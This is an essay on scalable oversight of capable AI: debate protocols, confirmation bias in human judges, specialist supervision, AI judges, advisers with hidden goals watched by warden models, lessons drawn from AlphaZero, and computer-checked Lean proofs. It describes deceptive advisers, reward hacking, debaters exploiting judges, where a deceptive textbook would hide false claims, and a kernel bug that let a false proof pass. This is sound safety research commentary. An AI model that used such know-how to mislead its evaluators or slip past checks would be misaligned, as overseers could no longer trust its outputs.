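The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The voting figures come from regrouping people who had already taken part.

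The people who read a debate improved by 16 points, but they began below 50%, so tossing a coin for their second answer would also have improved their score, to about 50%. Their final score of 57.6% is low for anyone who wants to rely on the verdict. Among answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, but these made up only 28% of the answers. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards brought no further improvement.

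The single adviser in this study defended the wrong answer half the time, so the result does not show that debate beats open consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer about 85% of the questions correctly on its own. People who asked it directly and believed its answers would have done far better than those who read debates, as long as the model was trying to be truthful. Debate is meant for cases where people can't assume the model is trying to be truthful.

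### Judges who have already seen the answer

Evaluators usually know what the AI has proposed before they start to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this affects evaluators' judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The team truthfully told participants that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

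In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to the AI for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong, which matter most for oversight, though the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

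The second experiment gave people better conditions. The team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list, written by the AI, of things to look up to check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Ten other people who had only a search engine also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

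Participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Someone who confirms five true claims in an answer may feel that she has checked it, even if a sixth claim is false. The lists of things to look up were also rather poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the items would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better critic might have helped more.

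The study also casts doubt on an earlier success, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model gave more accurate answers than either the people or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the original gain may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer everything they can.

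As of 2025, the team knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any method beat open consultancy.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the loyalty-points debate, Bob knew where the bug was. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which both sides of a debate know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

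Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of those claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and he has no practical way to do that. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten again. He would need to guess correctly about 300 times in a row, and the chance of even six correct guesses in a row is one in a million. The judge sees Bob fail to find a mistake, and Alice wins.

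In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. A debater who suspects that a 200-page economic forecast is wrong may have no such test. An earlier version of debate avoided this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but for software that would mean documenting every line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob can express doubt without locating the mistake. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. In each round except the last, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts. In the last round, the comparison is with a person's verdict. Alice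 gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses points if she named the wrong one.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

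0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

To profit, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the mistake is. The researchers prove that Bob can always find probabilities that she cannot reliably beat, using not much more computation than she does.

Their theorem has one part for honest provers and one for all provers. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her own subclaims and has a *stable* argument, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d measures the depth of the debate and ρ measures how unstable the argument is. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob can hold her average payoff to

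(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that he can make smaller by computing more. Training that rewards Alice with this payoff therefore gives her a reason to answer correctly.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Then ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 50% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

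The claim that a plan does no serious harm is more like the chain, because a single overlooked danger makes it false. If Alice cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, even when both debaters know it is true.

The theorem also assumes that the person judges the smallest claims correctly, which the experiments on confirmation bias give some reason to doubt. It further assumes that training finds the strategies the mathematics describes. It applies to averages over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare disastrous error. The limit on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten, so Alice can divide each claim into only a few parts. The result is theoretical, with no experiments on language models.

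The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Dividing the judgment among specialists

Some problems need more knowledge than any one person has. A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may still be certain it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial judgments to measure how often an AI is right, even when nobody knows all the correct answers.

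Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in her field is correct. She usually says no. They then count how often the AI avoided the options that specialists ruled out, and call that share q. The AI's accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the AI avoids the one the specialist ruled out 90% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so an AI that chooses that option 10% of the time must be wrong about 30% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

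Each of these judgments carries less information than a correct answer would. For an AI with 70% accuracy and four options, about 386 judgments give an estimate as precise as 100 correct answers would. The researchers also used the estimate to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

The method measures how good an AI is on average, but doesn't show whether a particular answer can be trusted. It also requires a fixed list of options with exactly one correct, which plans rarely have. A company could ask a chemist, an engineer and a lawyer to check their own parts of a plan for problems, but the formula would not apply. All three could also approve a plan whose danger lies between their fields or in a field none of them covers.

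### AI judges and their own biases

AI judges already do much of the rating in training, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps them less reliably than it helps people. One explanation is that the stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could help them little, while the weakest could not follow the arguments.

Using several AI judges does not necessarily help. Carro and colleagues gave judges different beliefs about a topic and had them discuss each debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the improvement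 may not come from the variety of models alone. Seven copies of one model are still likely to share mistakes, so counting their votes separately overstates their independence.

An AI judge may also be biased towards its own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's regular work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem if a company asks a model to review plans that the same model wrote. The model may overlook mistakes in the plans because it is prone to making the same ones.

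Debate can still be useful for training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debates to help a weak AI judge set rewards for a stronger model's answers. The debates helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI ratings, but in another 2026 study, the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

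Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

### Advice about what to do

Tasks based on court papers, scientific facts and multiple-choice questions all have answers that someone already knows. Two other experiments are closer to evaluating plans, because participants had to choose a course of action while an adviser tried to mislead them.

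In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions with an AI adviser. They had to hire one of two candidates, choose a business strategy to present to a board, pick an investment fund, and decide how much access to give a coding agent. In half of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a second AI, the warden, which read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything.

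Adding a warden reduced how often advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though it was a weaker model than the adviser. The warden helped least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers. With an honest adviser, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was watching. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about average returns as possible manipulation. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, these figures imply that a warden is worth having only when more than about one adviser in five is dishonest. If being manipulated is 100 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting honest advice, that threshold falls to about one in 400. The experimenters had not trained the advisers to get past the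 warden, and an adviser with that training would probably succeed more often.

The *Deception Chess* games tested a similar situation with human advisers. A weaker player had to beat a chess program with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. *Deception Chess* (2023), by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers about 1500 to 1600. Alex won, and said he found it much easier to compare his advisers' moves than to think of good moves himself, which supports Christiano's view.

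But Alex did not work out whom to trust. After the game, he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had given mostly good advice, planning to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. The same adviser once invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a strong-looking move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Alex and the other advisers also distrusted some of Zane's honest suggestions because they looked risky.

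In the second game, the player was a beginner and the advisers had ratings of about 1900. The honest adviser insisted that capturing a rook would be a terrible mistake, but one of the dishonest advisers recommended it. The player was running out of time and took the rook. He lost his queen on the next move and then lost the game. He was also confused about chess notation and thought that only one adviser was lying.

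Zane organised only these two games, so they are weak evidence about how well people can use advice from much stronger players. In the second game, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with the beginner. They argued about general principles instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to show the beginner why his advice was better.

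## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The honest adviser in the second *Deception Chess* game knew the right move but could not get a beginner to see why. A stronger player would have understood him. This suggests another way to use a very capable AI. Instead of asking it for a plan and deciding whether to trust it, people could ask for a textbook and study until they can judge the plan or make one themselves. (They could also ask for things they can check without much study, such as formal proofs or software tools.)

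The idea directly addresses Yudkowsky's air conditioner example. The physics that the smith lacked took centuries to discover, but pupils now learn enough of it in a few lessons to follow the design.

Yudkowsky does not think such knowledge has to be beyond human understanding. In MIRI's list, he imagines a textbook from the future that would contain "all of the simple ideas that actually work robustly in practice", and complains that nobody has it. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a function used in neural networks. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped function called the sigmoid, which carries training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero and works much better. Anyone in the field could have understood the ReLU in a minute, but finding it and showing that it worked took decades.

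Whether an AI could supply it depends partly on whether people can learn from a superhuman system. Chess is a good test because programs have played better than people for decades.

### Finding ideas inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its neural network still contained many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the network that human players do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

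When AlphaZero considers a move, it plays out many possible continuations, or lines, and picks the most promising. At each position along a line, the network holds thousands of internal numbers. The team compared the numbers on the line AlphaZero chose with those on lines it rejected, and looked for a set of weights, *v*, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers at step t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ stands for its numbers at the same step of a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the network had only three numbers, and they were 4, 7 and 2 on the chosen line and 4, 3 and 6 on the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives 7 for the chosen line and 3 for the rejected one, so the second number may represent something AlphaZero was aiming for. The team called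 each set of weights a concept, and preferred sets in which most weights are zero, to keep each concept simple.

Many concepts found this way are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. It searched only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. It then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

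The last filter was for novelty. The team fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both filters.

The team rejected 97.6% of the concepts, so it chose the grandmasters' lessons from a small, favourable sample. That figure is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, since some of the rejected concepts applied only to a single position.

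### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best move in each position, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Counting the repeats, each saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

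| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

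In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a square where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour tempts Black to advance a pawn that was protecting the king. In one line, White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and comes out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if that pawn has not moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn would help a later attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

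Another lesson failed, this one on AlphaZero's habit of staying a pawn behind to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this type before the lesson, but rejected the corresponding move in a new puzzle afterwards because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn. According to the 2023 version of the paper, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose something else. This is discouraging for oversight, because experts who had just had a lesson on a good plan considered it and still rejected it.

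### Better players, or better at agreeing with AlphaZero?

The study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange answers. The second set of puzzles may also have happened to be easier. The team did run a control when they taught neural networks, and networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on a concept. A similar test with people would give half the players unrelated lessons, but it would be hard to run because there are few players of this strength and each puzzle takes them a long time.

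With so few puzzles, luck is also hard to rule out. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But a net gain of 11 puzzles, spread across the concepts in this way, implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the published figure suggests. The team calls the study a proof of concept.

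The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but it measures agreement with the teacher. AlphaZero looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, while people often prefer a safer move that they are less likely to follow up badly, and the scoring counts that as a mistake. Superhuman programs can also be wrong. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, with moves that even a middling human player could counter. Students who learned from KataGo might pick up its blind spot too, and a test that used KataGo's moves as the answers would count this as progress.

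The experiment also asked grandmasters to find good moves, whereas an evaluator mostly judges moves that someone else proposes. Judging may be easier, in which case the 47% understates how useful the lessons were. But the grandmasters studied only lines that AlphaZero rated best. A closer test of oversight would mix in bad lines that look just as deep and measure whether trained players reject them more often than untrained ones.

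### What Go players learned from AI

Go offers much more data, because a whole profession began studying with AI at about the same time. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and expert players, describes a study in which the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players improved more than older ones.

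That alone would not show that the AI caused the improvement, but the review also describes a natural experiment with a comparison group, which the chess study lacked. Korean players doing military service had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did.

Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) found that people's decisions improved after superhuman AI appeared, and that this improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation. To rate 5.8 million human moves, the team had a program simulate 10,000 ways each game could continue, according to Scientific American. The new moves suggest that players were doing more than memorising, although a move no human had played before could still be copied from a program.

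Go professionals describe what they have learned from AI in modest terms. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Michelle Kim (MIT Technology Review, 2026) quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, as saying that top players have not yet been able to "deduce the general principles behind AI moves". One leading player told Kim that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016, compares the way people now train to copying from an answer key.

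Strong players do not all study this way. In a discussion on Karlsson's blog, a strong amateur says that the professional Michael Redmond explores a program's lines in depth and relates them to similar positions he has played, instead of just copying its moves. Go programs show moves, continuations and estimates of who is winning, but don't give reasons for them, and a commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* thinks the programs' strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. The chess grandmasters also learned from examples alone, because the team's method does not produce written descriptions. Both cases therefore test how much experts can learn without explanations. Experts might learn more from a teacher that could explain itself and answer questions.

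Even after years with AI tutors, people remain far behind AI at Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Given that gap, the rating formula predicts that the human would win about one game in 1,600. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, won a series against KataGo in 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game and more time, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains.

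### A textbook can mislead

One point on MIRI's list is that a sufficiently aware AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive people. A textbook is also an output, so an AI that would write a deceptive plan could also write a deceptive textbook.

But a textbook is easier to test than a plan, which people have to accept or reject as a whole. Readers can check a textbook's claims one at a time and try its methods on problems whose answers they already know. Suppose a book makes 1,000 testable claims and 5 of them are deliberately false. Readers who test 400 claims chosen at random have about a 92% chance of catching at least one false claim, and then they know not to trust the author. The claims in a good textbook also depend on one another, so a false principle in an early chapter tends to produce wrong answers to exercises in later ones.

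The calculation holds only if readers can test every claim. A careful deceiver would put the false statements where nobody can test them, and readers who ran 400 checks elsewhere would find nothing wrong. Checking might even do harm, because in experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in an AI's answer after researching it, whether or not it was right. In a book on controlling superintelligent AI, the untestable claims would include the most important ones, since readers could try its methods only on weaker systems and would have to judge whether the results carry over.

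A book can also mislead by leaving things out. A reader who has learned the subject is more likely to catch these omissions than one who has only checked the claims, because she can ask questions the book doesn't cover, as the chemists who warned about CFCs did.

### The author may be dangerous

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is to running the AI at all. As with plans, he thinks any AI able to supply the answer is too capable to trust. Testing the book does not address this objection, because the danger he describes begins when the AI is run.

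AlphaZero shows that superhuman knowledge is not always dangerous. It is far better at chess than the grandmasters in the study, but it is harmless because its knowledge is limited to chess. It also had no chance to mislead them, because the researchers took the lessons from its internal numbers and calculations instead of asking it for explanations. Schut and colleagues think their method could be a framework for other AI systems, but they did not test it on any.

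A textbook on AI alignment would need an author with much broader knowledge. It would have to cover how an AI might deceive its overseers, so its author would understand deception well. Developers could reduce the risk by asking for the book in instalments, each written by a system only slightly ahead of its readers. Each instalment would leave readers better prepared to check the next. This resembles the chain of AI agents that each check a stronger successor, except that people keep learning. But the process is slow. Professional Go players took nearly two years to absorb what they could from one new kind of program, and Yudkowsky expects that careless competitors would not wait.

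### Some skill may not fit in a book

Part of AlphaZero's strength comes from examining far more positions than a person can, and people can't learn to do that. The rest may consist of thousands of small judgments that no short principle summarizes, which would explain why Go professionals talk about intuition. Other kinds of expertise could be similar. An AI might predict which drugs will work by weighing millions of faint chemical clues, and an accurate textbook on its method would have to list them all, which is too many for anyone to learn.

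But learners can benefit from a skill without being able to put it into words. A Go player who has only a gut feeling can test it on new positions to learn how far to trust it. An evaluator could do the same wherever there are problems with known answers, and approve only the kinds of plans she has shown she can judge. She could be less skilled than the AI as long as she could recognise when a plan was beyond her.

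Games have plenty of those known answers, which may be why nearly all the evidence comes from them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) still describes gameplay as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. A Go player with a bad intuition finds out within hours by losing games, but someone who has studied an AI's textbook on economic policy doesn't get such quick, clear feedback.

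## Computer-checked proofs and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics gives much quicker and clearer feedback than economic policy, because a computer can check a proof that no person has read. In 2026, AI systems began writing computer-checkable proofs in large numbers, for both theorems and software. People can rely on these proofs without being able to write or even follow them, which makes the proofs the strongest evidence against the view that nobody can check the work of a far more capable AI.

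### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it, whereas an ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

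A Lean user supplies a statement, which gives the exact claim, and a proof, which is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the slides for a talk, illustrates this with odd numbers. He defines a number n as odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd has to supply a suitable k:

`example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩`

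The 1 is the proposed k, and `by decide` makes Lean check that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the 1 were a 2, Lean would reject the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. To show that the square of every odd number is odd, suppose n = 2k + 1. Then

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so n² is also one more than twice a whole number. The kernel checks this algebra once, and the result holds for every odd number. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

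The kernel checks the finished code from scratch, so the result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or whether the author is honest. An AI trying to pass off a false theorem could draft a million bad proofs, and a kernel without bugs would reject them all. A human reviewer is much easier to fool, as in the earlier example of an AI that privately drafts 500 disastrous plans.

### Bugs in the checker

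The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug. It also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by other programmers in another language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that happened to let the proof through as well. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

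Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all the bugs the AI found.

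Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Some trust is still needed, because the official kernel checked that proof and con-leche depends on the software that runs it. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, says he has not seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

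### Did Lean check the right statement?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement. It cannot confirm that the statement is what the author meant.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version that makes this claim for all natural numbers. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

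That mistake is fairly harmless, because someone would notice when no proof worked. A mistake that makes a statement *easier* to prove is more dangerous. Lean's official website defines a prime as a number n greater than 1 that has no divisor k with 1 < k < n. Suppose someone types k ≤ n instead of k < n. Every number divides itself, so no number would count as prime. Lean's kernel would then correctly accept a proof that every prime is greater than a million, because there would be no counterexample.

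How hard a statement is to check depends on the definitions it uses, and can have little to do with how hard the theorem was to prove. One AI-written proof about the Riemann zeta function takes up a 199-page paper, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The Hodge conjecture, which nobody had proved when Xena's post appeared in November, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions it needs.

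In the same month, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. According to the theorem, every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had replaced a real group with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But this reasoning works only for errors that make the theorem false. If an entry on the list were accidentally broad enough to include every group, the theorem would be trivial and the computer would still accept its proof.

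In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing is more likely to do lasting damage than good. Errors in a library can spread, since later theorems build on its definitions. De Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, which would take a person over 30 years to read at one line per second without stopping.

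### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

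A low success rate does little harm when a computer can pick out the successes, as it did in the Stanford group's search for machine-learning ideas. But fewer than half the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and the published figures differ because they count different things:

- The figure of about 45% in Xena's post is the share of the 722 manuscripts that came with *some* Lean code.
- OpenAI's figure of about 42% is for main results that it had formalised, 300 out of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge.

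Even when a paper has Lean code, the code may not cover its main claim. Buzzard found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were finished. The company said it would add more as it obtained them, so counts may also differ by date.

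OpenAI had been more thorough two months earlier, in August, when it released solutions to ten longstanding problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs.

### How errors came to light

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

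The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean kept the other papers free of errors. All three came from one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without it anyway. The better reason to trust the Lean proofs is that the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. If the faulty step had been part of a formal proof, the wrong sign would have made the check fail.

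The formalised papers have a different sort of problem, which people find by comparing the formal statement with the written one. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still had not done this and other basic tests for many papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

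Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

Formalisation also finds errors in papers by people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom Math's AI found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while working through the classification of finite simple groups. Referees and later readers had evidently missed them or not thought them worth correcting. But a formalisation can itself be poor. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, and Quanta describes the result as "riddled with errors".

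Another kind of mismatch can leave the theorem true but the paper wrong. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and released a Lean version with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true, because any valid proof is enough. But a student who learns the method from the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

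Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's use of the halting problem, this result concerns the worst cases, and a reader can often ask for a clearer text instead. It still matters for plans, because people usually write them in much looser language than mathematics.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

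Computers now check proofs far faster than people can understand them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. But mathematicians expect to need years to understand the October release. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read.

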